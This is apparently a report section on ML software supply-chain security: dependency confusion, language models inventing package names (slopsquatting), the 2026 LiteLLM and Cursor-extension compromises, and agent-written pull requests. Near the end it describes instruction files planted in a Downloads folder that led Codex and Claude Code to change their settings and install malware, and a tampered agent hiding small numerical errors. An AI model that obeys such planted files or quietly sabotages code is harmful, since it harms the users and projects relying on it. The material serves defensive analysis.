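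Stufft had considered index priority in PEP 708 and rejected it. Python's developers had spent more than 15 years teaching users that the order of indexes does not matter, and a user who gets the order wrong receives the wrong package without an error. These are fair objections to index priority as a complete solution, but it would still have protected people from the false torchtriton without any coordination between indexes.

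The remaining exposure depends on how each user sets up the installer:

| Setup | Where the package comes from | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| pip with PyPI and an extra index | Whichever index has the best version | An outsider registers the private name on PyPI |
| pip with a private index in place of PyPI | The private index | The private index itself mixes in public packages with the same names |
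| uv with its default settings | The first index that has the name | The name is missing from the private index, or the user lists the indexes in the wrong order |
| uv with "unsafe-best-match" | Whichever index has the best version | The same as for pip with an extra index |
| uv with a package tied to one index | That index | The package's dependencies come from somewhere else |

Astral's documentation shows how to take PyTorch's main package from PyTorch's index and everything else from PyPI, but this setup can give a false sense of safety. In December 2022, an installer with equivalent settings would have looked for torchtriton on PyPI and found the malicious version. To prevent this, the user would have had to tie torchtriton to PyTorch's index as well.

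According to Sarahan, if one index is unreachable, pip prints a warning and continues with the others, so an outage of a private server could also cause pip to request the package from PyPI. A lock file would reject an unexpected file in these cases, but if the tool that wrote the lock file had already chosen the false package, every later installation would install it too.

People still upload packages of this kind. In August 2026, a database of malicious packages added one from PyPI named nvtorch-oot-nightly, version 99999.0.1. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-11425* (2026), the name could plausibly belong to an internal NVIDIA or PyTorch package. During installation, the code contacts a remote server and reveals the machine's network address, which would help a bug bounty hunter or an attacker trying to break in.

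## Package names invented by language models

Torchtriton was already the name of a real package when an outsider registered it on PyPI. Language models also invent package names, so the code they write for a programmer may import or install a package that has never existed. Usually the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But if an attacker has since registered the name, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs, as in dependency confusion.

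Researchers call the mistake a package hallucination and the attack slopsquatting. The second term combines "AI slop" with typosquatting, the older practice of registering misspelt names. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested "slopsquatting" in April 2025, in a conversation about registries' logs of failed requests. Those logs show which missing packages people try to install, and so which names an attacker would most want to register.

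### How a model arrives at a false name

A language model writes a package name a few characters at a time, choosing pieces that are likely to follow the text so far. It cannot consult a list of packages unless someone connects it to one. For a common task, the likely pieces form a name that appeared many times in the training text, but for an unusual task they may combine familiar parts into a plausible name that no package has. In one example from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 imported the nonexistent `@opentelemetry/auto` alongside the real `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. The invented name is harmless because outsiders cannot publish under the `@opentelemetry` prefix.

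Some false names are real names used in the wrong place. For example, Python programmers install a package called Pillow, but their code imports it as PIL. Tutorials often refer to a package by its import name, and Churilov suggests that this could teach several models the same wrong name. Models also mix up languages. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, found that 8.7% of the Python packages that models invented were real JavaScript packages. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names differed from a real one by two characters or fewer, and nearly half differed by at least six. A registry that blocks names closely resembling those of popular packages would therefore miss most of them.

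An attacker also needs the model to invent the same name again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can repeat this test and register only the names that recur. Registration is free, and Churilov's survey of five models cost about $1,160 in fees to the companies that run them.

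### The 2024 baseline

In a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Spracklen and colleagues used 16 language models to generate 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. Half of the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

It is hard to tell from code alone which packages it needs, and only 7% of the output contained an install command. So the researchers also asked each model which packages its code required and, separately, which packages would suit the original task. They compared the answers with lists of every package on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

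Of 2.23 million package names generated by language models, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 distinct names, 81% of which came from only one model, so an attacker in 2024 would usually have had to target the users of a particular model.

### The same prompts on 2026 models

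In April 2026, Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models and collected 199,840 responses. This time, Churilov took the package names from install commands and import statements in the responses instead of asking the models for lists. A model asked to list packages may name some it would never have used, so the results are only roughly comparable with those from 2024.

In November, Churilov checked the names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry. Churilov counted a name as missing only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name still counted as invented if someone registered a package under it after the model generated the name.

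| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Generations with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented package names per mention but the lowest per generation, largely because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, is no longer far behind the commercial ones. All five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result.

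These figures come from the fourth version of Churilov's paper, which corrected higher figures in earlier versions. The earlier versions counted some newer packages as invented because they checked names against package lists from 2025. They also counted correct import statements as inventions whenever the import name differed from the package name. The corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they removed 296 of the 1,394 names counted as invented, including 189 correct imports.

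Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that some measurements count Python's built-in modules as invented because PyPI does not list them, which can raise the measured rate of invented names by as much as 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked for this error and found that it had not affected the results.

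All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Earlier versions of the paper reported 127. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of models from four different companies. Four of the npm names are unavailable because their prefix belongs to the Ember project, and the security company Socket judged the other 12 open to registration. Nobody has published how many of the 88 PyPI names are available.

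### Whether anyone registers the names

Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and Socket on 29 April 2026, then accidentally put it in a public repository the next day. The list stayed there until 7 November, which made it possible to test whether publishing such names leads people to register them.

Churilov mainly compared published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. After matching the two groups for name frequency and length, Churilov found that people had registered none of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones. Across the whole study, people registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. The rate was almost the same for published names (1 of 104) and unpublished ones (24 of 2,178).

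Publication therefore had no detectable effect, but the test was weak. With groups this small, it could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10% or more. Few people may have seen the list, since an archived copy had only 20 downloads. A list that circulated among attackers might have a different effect.

One of the 25 registrations contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22, so their purpose is unknown. Some may be ordinary projects whose authors happened to choose the same name, and defenders also reserve names to keep attackers out.

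The models also suggested at least 23 names that had already been used for malware. Thirteen were on npm, which has replaced the malicious packages with its own placeholders. Socket considered names held this way unexploitable. The other ten were on PyPI, which has removed the packages. Churilov regards names with this history as natural targets because models still suggest them after the registries have removed the malware.

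### What the rates imply for 10,000 generations

At Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 2.75%, about 275 of every 10,000 generations would include an invented package name. If each name has the 1.1% chance of registration that Churilov measured, about three of those 275 generations would name a package that somebody has since registered.

Not all of those packages would be harmful. If the one confirmed case among the 25 registrations was the only malicious package, the expected number of dangerous generations would be about 0.12 in 10,000, or roughly one in 80,000. If all 22 uninspected packages were also malicious, the expected number would be about 2.8 in 10,000.

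The calculation assumes that:

- each affected generation contains one invented name
- common and rare inventions are equally likely to be registered
- the packages are already on the registry when the model names them, and stay there
- the user installs whatever the model names

The last assumption exaggerates the danger, since some people will notice a strange package or never run the code. The second could understate it, because a competent attacker would choose names that recur, and a single popular name could account for many generations. The estimate also leaves out any name that an attacker had registered before April 2026, because Churilov's method counts it as a real package.

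Even a low rate matters at scale. On the same assumptions, a million generations would include between 12 and about 280 dangerous ones.

### Ordinary tasks and obscure ones

The five models Churilov tested answered each prompt once, without web access and without running their code. None is among the strongest models of late 2026, and GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting. These conditions probably made the rates higher than they would be for a current coding agent. But the prompts had been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would lower the rates.

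The choice of task may matter even more. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, gave six models 189 ordinary Python tasks that called for well-known libraries. None of the 1,134 responses imported a package that did not exist. The six models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Churilov found invented names in 5.11% of that model's Python responses. At that rate, about ten of its 189 responses would have contained one.

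Hillah and colleagues then used 100 prompts about obscure or made-up libraries, and 244 of the 600 responses imported something that did not exist. Some of these prompts told the model to use a library the researchers had invented, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would make up a name unprompted. But people do ask for libraries they half remember or have seen in another model's answer. Programmers may meet invented names regularly in obscure areas and almost never when working with mainstream tools.

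### Agents that can look a package up

A coding agent with terminal access can find out whether a package exists. If it tries to install a missing one, it sees the command fail. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) recorded what Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did when a task needed a package. In Python and JavaScript, the agents mostly added packages with commands that consult the registry. For Java, Opus checked the registry before listing dependencies in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in 14.

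This is indirect evidence, because Sharma and colleagues were measuring how often agents choose outdated versions. They built their tasks around the most downloaded packages in each registry, which made invented names less likely. No comparable figure exists for how often the strongest agents of late 2026 try to install invented packages.

In *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park tested coding agents on the ten tasks for which 2025 models had invented the most packages. The agents invented about half as many. The Cursor editor, with tools for live web searches and up-to-date documentation, invented even fewer, but it still produced some false names, including terms borrowed from JavaScript. Ten tasks are too few for a reliable rate, and the models are now well out of date.

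A lookup also fails in the most important case, when an attacker has registered the invented name, because it finds a package and the agent carries on. The lookup filters out only the invented names that nobody has registered, which were harmless anyway. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) add in *Package Hallucinations* that an attacker can write convincing documentation and set up a GitHub project to go with the package, which could mislead even a careful person.

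In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tried to estimate how many suspicious names a PyPI lookup would miss. They ran small models with a detector that looked up each name on PyPI and examined the records of any package it found. Half of the 179 names it flagged were already on PyPI, and many of those were import names that someone had registered as separate packages. The detector relied mainly on how many maintainers a package had and whether it linked to GitHub, so a flag does not mean that the package was malicious.

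An agent can also pick up a false package name that another model invented. *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article by Durnas for the security company Aikido, describes 47 instruction files for coding agents, all written by a language model. They told agents to run an npm package that did not exist. Other people copied the files, and the name spread to 237 repositories before the Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen registered it in January 2026. The package then received a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the instructions. A more accurate model might still have made the mistake, because it would have been following written instructions rather than its own memory.

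People also copy such names. In early 2024 the researcher Bar Lanyado registered a name that models often invented and uploaded an empty package under it. The package received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the false install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. Durnas also describes a malicious npm package that fits the pattern of slopsquatting, but Aikido cannot prove that the package's author chose the name because models suggest it.

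### Stopping invented names

Developers can train a model to invent fewer packages. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a small DeepSeek model on examples that contained only real packages, and its rate of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7%. However, the share of standard programming problems it solved also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

Another method, retrieval, adds the names of relevant real packages to the prompt, but it reduced the same model's rate only to 12.2%. Djire and colleagues tested retrieval on eight small open models in four programming languages, and it helped in 18 of the 32 model-language combinations. They also found that including made-up package names in the prompt could raise the rate by up to 45 percentage points.

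Neither method is guaranteed to block every invented name. A program outside the model can provide that guarantee, at least for names that nobody has registered. YUL, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, checks each change to a project's list of dependencies before the agent can save it. If a package is missing from the registry, YUL blocks the change and tells the agent to use a real one. In a demonstration, the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. The agent attempted the edit as instructed, but YUL blocked it.

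*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) intervenes earlier, while the model is still writing the name. When the program detects an install command, it allows only text that could still become a name on an approved list. If the list contained only numpy and numba and the model had written "num", the program would allow only "py" or "ba" next, and would let the name end only when it was complete. In tests on five models, this eliminated invented packages from install commands and added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds to each response.

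PackMonitor needs the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, so only the company running the model, or someone running an open one, can use it. It does not change import statements, so a person may still try to install an invented package named in one. It can also steer the model towards a package that exists but does the wrong job.

The protection also depends on the list. If the list is a current copy of PyPI, it will include an attacker's package soon after the attacker registers it. A company can instead list only packages it has examined, but then someone has to examine each new package before the model can recommend it.

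## The LiteLLM compromise and tampered coding tools

A package can be malicious even when the user installs it under the correct name. In March 2026, people who installed LiteLLM, a popular package, from PyPI received versions that stole their credentials. In October, users of the code editor Cursor received an altered copy of a well-known coding agent's extension. In both cases, the attackers used stolen credentials to replace the released software, so even a perfect review of the source code would not have stopped them. Neither attack relied on a flaw in AI-written code.

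### Why LiteLLM holds so many secrets

Companies that sell access to language models accept requests in different formats. LiteLLM, a Python package from BerriAI, lets a program write every request in one format and translates it into the format the chosen provider accepts. A company can also run LiteLLM as a proxy, a server that passes requests from all its programs to the providers.

Each provider issues its customers an API key, a secret sent with every request that identifies which account to bill. LiteLLM needs a key for each provider it contacts, so one LiteLLM server may hold the keys to all of a company's model accounts. The server often also holds passwords for the databases where the company records usage and spending. According to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the malicious versions searched for model keys and many other secrets, including cloud credentials,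 SSH keys and the secrets of CI machines.

### From a security scanner to a publishing token

The attack began with Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy automatically on their CI machines, where it can access stored secrets.

On 19 March a group calling itself TeamPCP used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, and Aqua's own release system then distributed it through several download sites. The group also tampered with trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy on GitHub's CI machines. It moved nearly all of the component's version labels to malicious code, so even projects that had asked for a particular older version received the new code. That code collected the secrets on each machine and sent them to the attackers, who used what they stole to reach other projects. Datadog reconstructed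 the sequence:

| Date in March 2026 | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Published a malicious Trivy and stole secrets from machines that ran it |
| 20 March | Began using stolen npm tokens to spread malware through dozens of npm packages |
| 22 March | Renamed 44 repositories in Aqua's internal GitHub organisation |
| 23 March | Tampered with two CI components and two editor extensions from Checkmarx, another security company |
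| 24 March | Published two malicious versions of LiteLLM |
| 27 March | Published two malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for telephone services |

Datadog does not explain how the attackers obtained the credentials they used on 19 March. Its timeline also leaves out hackerbot-claw, a reportedly AI-operated GitHub account linked to an earlier breach of Trivy. The timeline is therefore no evidence for or against an AI agent's involvement.

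It is not certain how the attackers got LiteLLM's publishing token. PyPI's *Incident Report* states as fact that a compromised copy of Trivy exposed it, but Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, written during the investigation, calls this a working hypothesis. LiteLLM's CI pipeline did install Trivy, but every run that Boost Security sampled between 19 and 24 March installed the clean previous version. LiteLLM's GitHub workflows did not use trivy-action. If Trivy was the route, a developer or another CI job most likely downloaded the malicious version directly from GitHub or as a container image.

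A LiteLLM maintainer also blamed Trivy in the project's CI pipeline, but the page they cited drew on outside research, including Boost Security's. PyPI may have known more, since it published its report later and had worked with LiteLLM's maintainers, but the report does not give its evidence. The Trivy explanation is plausible because the same group attacked both projects within five days, but the exact machine and download remain unconfirmed.

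The CI job that installed Trivy had access to more than 230 secrets, including credentials for publishing to PyPI, keys for several cloud services, production database addresses, and keys for the model providers that LiteLLM supports. The job was meant to run security tests, and it is hard to see why those tests needed permission to publish the package.

### Two releases with no matching source

On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. According to Boost Security, neither version had a matching release on GitHub or went through the project's usual CI pipeline. Reviewing every change in the repository that day would not have revealed the malware.

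In the xz attack, thousands of lines of generated scripts helped to hide the difference between the release and the repository. With LiteLLM, the mismatch was obvious to anyone who looked, because PyPI offered two version numbers that GitHub did not have. A simple program could have spotted this, but pip does not compare the two, and few people would think to do it by hand before a routine upgrade.

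The two versions contained the same malware but triggered it differently. Version 1.82.7 stole credentials only if a program used LiteLLM's proxy code. Version 1.82.8 began stealing them the next time any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. A maintainer said that people who ran the proxy from the project's container image were safe because the image used fixed package versions.

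Callum McMahon was among those who reported the malware to PyPI. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how he used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to investigate. Claude inspected a fresh download in an isolated container, confirmed that it contained the malicious file, and suggested the address of PyPI's security team. PyPI received 13 reports through a button it had added in 2024. It then quarantined the project, which stopped people from downloading it.

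### How many people installed it

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions. The first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the project at 2 hours and 32 minutes. The malicious versions had roughly 50 times as many downloads as the fake torchtriton package, which had about 2,400 in five days.

PyPI also used these figures to estimate how many installations would accept whatever version was newest. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. The calculation is:

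- 152 minutes × 1,700 installs a minute ≈ 258,000 installs
- 119,000 ÷ 258,000 ≈ 46%

This agrees with PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installations did not specify a version. The result would be 53% if there were 15 million weekly installs and 39% if there were 20 million. The attack took place on a Tuesday, when traffic was probably above the weekly average, so the true share may be towards the lower end.

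The number of victims is harder to estimate. As with torchtriton, repeated downloads by CI machines inflate the download count, and some people who installed 1.82.7 never used the proxy. But a single installation on a shared build machine could expose a whole company's credentials. Datadog advised anyone who had installed either version to assume that the attackers had every credential accessible from the machine.

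A faster response from PyPI could have prevented only some of the downloads. If downloads arrived at a steady rate, about 62,000 came before anyone had reported the malware. To prevent those, users would have needed a lock file or a waiting period before installing new releases.

The attackers compromised Telnyx three days later, and it remained exposed for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM. PyPI automatically quarantined the project after reports from people it had designated as trusted. Both projects have since adopted trusted publishing, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones.

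### A warning the attackers could close

At 11:48 UTC on 24 March, a researcher posted a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page. An hour later someone closed it without comment, using the account of a person with control over BerriAI's repositories. Boost Security concluded that the attackers had taken over the account, because within minutes someone was also using it to vandalise the company's repositories.

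The attackers then buried the warning under spam. Of the 334 comments that Boost Security collected, 293 repeated one of eight stock phrases, such as thanks for a helpful answer. They came from 123 accounts. Most looked like real developers' accounts, and 42% were at least six years old. Boost Security thinks the attackers had stolen these developers' login sessions with earlier malware. At least 72% of the accounts had also posted spam about the Trivy attack. Many of the accounts had years of activity, unlike the fake accounts in the xz attack, so a long GitHub history is poor evidence that an account's owner wrote a particular comment.

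PyPI kept receiving reports through its reporting button, which the attackers did not control. If the project's own page had been the only place to report the compromise, the attackers could have used the hijacked account to delay the response considerably.

The same account made 70 of BerriAI's private repositories public in just over three minutes. Boost Security identified seven of them as production deployments for customers, including Adobe and the research company Ipsos. Another repository contained stored credentials. The leak could help someone plan an attack on those customers, but it is not evidence that anyone broke into their systems. Among AI companies, BerriAI has the clearest publicly documented losses from the attack.

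### The altered Claude Code extension

Programmers can add Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to the Cursor editor through an extension. On 29 October 2026, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, Cursor's extension marketplace offered altered copies of this extension, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. They were available for about 11 hours, more than four times as long as the malicious LiteLLM, but far fewer people were exposed. Cursor says at most 5,000 users were affected.

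In Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, the company explained how the attacker had reached the marketplace:

1. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs models for other businesses. The attacker obtained the key through Fireworks.
2. The key opened a store of coding agent traces, which are records of past sessions between users and agents. Cursor had permission to train models on them. A few contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.
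3. Those credentials let the attacker into some of the online services that Cursor used, where there were more credentials to steal.
4. The attacker used a stolen credential to place altered copies of the extension on the marketplace's cache, the storage from which users' editors download extensions.

As with LiteLLM, each theft provided the means for the next, but this chain passed through traces of coding agents' work, a kind of data that barely existed a few years ago. A coding agent reads settings files and the output of commands, so its traces can include any password that appeared in them. Cursor says that fewer than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials exposed in the traces, but that was still enough for the attacker to continue.

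Fireworks had two breaches that month. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the company discovered the first on 6 October and attributed it to a well-known criminal group seeking money. In the second, attackers broke into a cloud provider on 23 October and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines the next day. Cursor does not specify which breach exposed its key. Some customers of Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, were also affected through Fireworks.

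### Conflicting accounts of the source

Early reports disagreed about where the altered extension came from. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) traces the corrections. The security company Phorion first named Open VSX, a public extension registry that several editors use, then corrected this to Cursor's marketplace on 30 October. Phorion's chief technology officer told the news site Ars Technica that the malicious version came from Anthropic's official account on the marketplace. One researcher published a post titled "Anthropic hacked". An Anthropic employee replied that nobody had compromised the company's systems or its staff's laptops, and that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload the altered extension.

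Cursor's statement of 13 November supports the employee. Because the attacker put the files directly on the cache, the files could appear under Anthropic's name without anyone entering an Anthropic account. Cursor had an obvious motive to blame Anthropic if the evidence allowed it, which makes its statement more credible. Its claim that the trouble began at Fireworks serves its own interests more, but Fireworks has confirmed that attackers stole secrets from it that month.

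Anthropic submits its extension to Open VSX and Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace, and warns that it does not audit such marketplaces. Cursor's own marketplace takes extensions from Open VSX, which Cursor says never had the malware. Cursor also found no tampering with its editor, the editor's official updates, or any other extension in its marketplace. The affected copies were versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 for Windows and macOS. Cursor's first notice listed only 2.1.313, so a user with 2.1.312 who checked on the first day could have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

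The altered extension sent details of the user's machine to the attacker and tried to install a backdoor that would let the attacker log in. The backdoor attempt failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. Even so, uninstalling the extension left files behind, and Cursor told affected users to replace any credentials accessible from the machine.

Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, so many users may have received the altered copy without choosing to install anything. The updates delivered the malware in this case, although prompt updates usually improve security by delivering fixes quickly.

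### What a tampered coding tool can reach

A malicious coding tool endangers every project its user works on, even those that don't depend on the tool, while a malicious library endangers the programs that depend on it. PyTorch's list of dependencies does not include the editors and extensions its contributors use, and neither would a lock file made from that list. A company could therefore check every package in its training system without learning anything about the tools used to write the code.

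An extension runs with the same permissions as the editor, so it can usually read whatever source code and keys the programmer can. A coding agent also edits files and runs commands as part of its normal work, which makes harmful actions harder to notice. Suppose a PyTorch contributor asks a tampered agent to speed up an operation. The agent could do so and also add a small numerical error. The commit would carry the contributor's name, and if somebody found the error later, it would look like an honest mistake by the contributor or the model.

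PyTorch's reviewers would see that change before it was merged and could catch the error. But if the tool instead stole a maintainer's publishing token, the attacker could upload a release directly, without review, as with LiteLLM. PyPI describes this as a cycle in which malware steals credentials from developers' machines and attackers use them to infect more packages.

Code written by a tampered tool also remains after the tool is removed. A team that found one would have to re-examine everything its users had produced during the exposure. Git would help only partly, because it records the author of each commit but not normally the version of the agent that wrote the code. Cursor did not mention any attempt to change users' code when it described the malware in the October attack. The attacker sought access to the machines and, where the attempt succeeded, could have changed code later.

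### Harmful instructions for a genuine agent

An attacker can also change the files a coding tool reads without tampering with the tool itself. Coding agents look for instruction files in their working folder and treat them much like requests from the user. The files written by language models spread a false npm package name this way by accident. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* summarises a deliberate case, which the security company Forever Security described on 22 October 2026. A file in a customer's Downloads folder, disguised as engineering guidelines, contained instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex to change its own settings and install a malicious npm package. Forever Security's product blocked the installation, and npm later removed the package.

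When the researchers recreated the attack in isolation, Codex ran the program specified in the file in more than 90% of attempts. They also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, which changed its settings as instructed in about half of tests. These rates come from a company that sells protection against such attacks. They apply only once an agent has begun to follow a file in a trusted folder, and don't measure how often programmers encounter such files.

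Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents are meant to follow instruction files in trusted folders. Websites can place files in the Downloads folder without the user's approval. Codex treats that folder as trusted only after the user has worked there, so programmers can avoid this attack by never starting the agent in Downloads.

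## Agent-written pull requests in PyTorch and Transformers

Most AI-written code reaches machine learning projects with no attacker involved. Someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug or add a feature, then opens a pull request with the result. PyTorch receives many of these pull requests, and so does Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading, training and running published models.

### What Transformers receives

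In March 2026, the Transformers project was receiving more pull requests each day than its team could review, and most came from coding agents. One maintainer told colleagues on Slack that they needed to "do something drastic". Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) describes what the company learned by studying these pull requests.

In the third quarter of 2025, Transformers received about 44 of these pull requests a month. In April 2026 it received 167. A language model sorted 772 of them, from June 2025 onwards, by title and description:

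| Type | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New features, such as support for another model | 326 | 42% |
| Fixes for defects | 299 | 39% |
| Documentation, mostly translations | 97 | 13% |
| Changes to CI, tidying and other chores | 50 | 6% |

Hugging Face does not explain how it identified agent-written pull requests, so the counts are approximate. Over the period, documentation fell from 24% of the total to 5%, while features rose from 31% to 43%, or from roughly 14 a month to 72. This shift makes review more important, because a new feature, unlike a translation, adds code that users will run.

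Many submissions repeat each other. One issue asked for the same mechanical edit in the files of many models, and 39 people each sent a pull request that made the edit for a single model. Each changed a different file, so they were not duplicates, but a maintainer would have had to do the same thinking 39 times. One combined pull request could have replaced them all. True duplicates are also common. When someone reports a visible bug, 10 or 20 attempts at the same fix may arrive within hours.

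Hugging Face suggests treating these submissions as donations of computing time. Even a wrong fix may point to a real fault, and if 28 pull requests all try to fix the code that splits text into pieces for a model, that code probably needs attention. This is reasonable, but the 28 pull requests are not independent evidence, because many contributors use the same few models, which can make the same mistaken diagnosis just as they invent the same package names. The project's contribution guide warns that agents often accept a user's faulty bug report and try to fix problems that do not exist.

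Most of the people submitting these pull requests are students and junior programmers who want to help but cannot tell whether the agent's work is correct. Hugging Face considered blocking new accounts, or people with no merged pull requests, but did not want to shut out beginners. Such filters would also have limited value against attackers, since many of the accounts that spammed LiteLLM's warning page were years old.

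The team chose written rules instead, and tightened them over time. In version 5.10.2 of its guide *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers*, Hugging Face asked new users not to submit pull requests written purely by agents, but let them use agents for drafting and diagnosis. It later asked first-time contributors not to use agents to create issues or pull requests. Maintainers will probably close anything that looks agent-written without reviewing it. Hugging Face still welcomes AI-assisted work from more experienced contributors if they coordinate it with the team beforehand, check every changed line and disclose the tools they used.

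### The merge experiment

Hugging Face also tested what would happen if Transformers accepted every open pull request. It made a separate copy of the repository and had agents work through the pull requests in groups. For each group, an agent tried to merge the changes, ran checks, and judged whether the combined result was valid. It could also repair a change or leave it out. In one group, the agent merged six fixes one after another, and the checks passed each time. In another, the agent abandoned one pull request because the code had since changed, and undid a second that failed its checks. Three contributors had proposed a feature that Transformers already had.

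The team then ran three small language models on the original library and on the merged copy. It scored them on samples from three benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text). The scores did not change:

| Model | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
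| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Hugging Face concluded that "nothing broke", but added that a serious test would cover more models and compare full CI test results.

The experiment is weak evidence that the merged code was sound. Every score is a multiple of 0.05, which suggests that each test had only 20 questions. If a fault in the merged code changed 1% of a model's answers at random, a single 20-question test would have about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of missing it.

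Combining all nine tests helps less than the number of questions suggests. With 180 questions, the chance that no answer changes is 0.99^180, or about 16%. But the score falls only when a correct answer becomes wrong, and the models answered 29 of the 180 questions correctly. Ignoring wrong answers that become right, the chance that the fault changes none of those 29 is 0.99^29, or about 75%. Two of the nine scores were already zero, so those tests could not have revealed any damage.

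The tests also used only two families of models, so they would have missed a pull request that broke the code for some other model. They would miss most security flaws too, since code can copy a user's access keys to a stranger's server without changing any of the models' answers.

### PyTorch's playbook

PyTorch's developers discussed AI coding at a meeting in May 2026, and one of them, Edward Yang, published the resulting guidelines on 30 May in *PyTorch's playbook for AI coding, as of May 2026*. Yang (2026) describes them as partly a record of what some of the team already did and partly a proposal for everyone else.

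For ordinary contributions, a person should read every line and take responsibility for it. Authors should also make review easier, for example by keeping cosmetic edits out of changes that affect behaviour and suggesting a reading order for large ones. If a reviewer writes a question, a person should answer it. Reviewers should put routine questions to an AI tool first and ask the author only the questions that remain unanswered.

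Someone who wants to send many agent-written pull requests at once, perhaps to clear a backlog of small bugs, first needs agreement that the fixes are worth the reviewers' time. The person running the agents does the first round of review and corrects the agents as feedback comes in.

PyTorch keeps AI-written code that nobody has read out of its main repository. Such code goes in separate experimental repositories, where mistakes affect fewer people and the team can release corrections faster. Even there, a named person must own the code and review its overall design. A person should also design the boundary between that code and everything else, so that the team could throw it away and rewrite it. Yang would consider one exception for the main repository, where unread code could be allowed if a verifier that people have reviewed checks its output. This could suit a program that searches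 for a faster way to do a calculation, if a simple verifier could confirm each answer. The verifier would have to check security as well as correctness, because a program can return the right answer and still read files it should not.

The playbook also announces plans to approve some changes automatically. Meta already uses a system called RADAR, which estimates the risk of each change and approves those that meet its criteria. PyTorch intends to build an open-source version. Because the method relies on trusting the author, PyTorch's version would approve changes only from maintainers who already have approval rights over the affected files.

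Meta's RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them, with one-fiftieth as many production incidents as human-reviewed code, according to *RADAR at Meta* (2026), a summary of the company's paper. Another summary, *RADAR*, reports that people reverted these changes one-thirteenth as often as normal ones. However, RADAR selects changes that it considers safe and leaves the riskier ones to people, so we would expect a lower incident rate even if human reviewers were better at finding faults. The figures support using RADAR on simple changes by trusted authors, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle sabotage. Someone in Jia Tan's position, with approval rights and a good record, would count as a trusted author.

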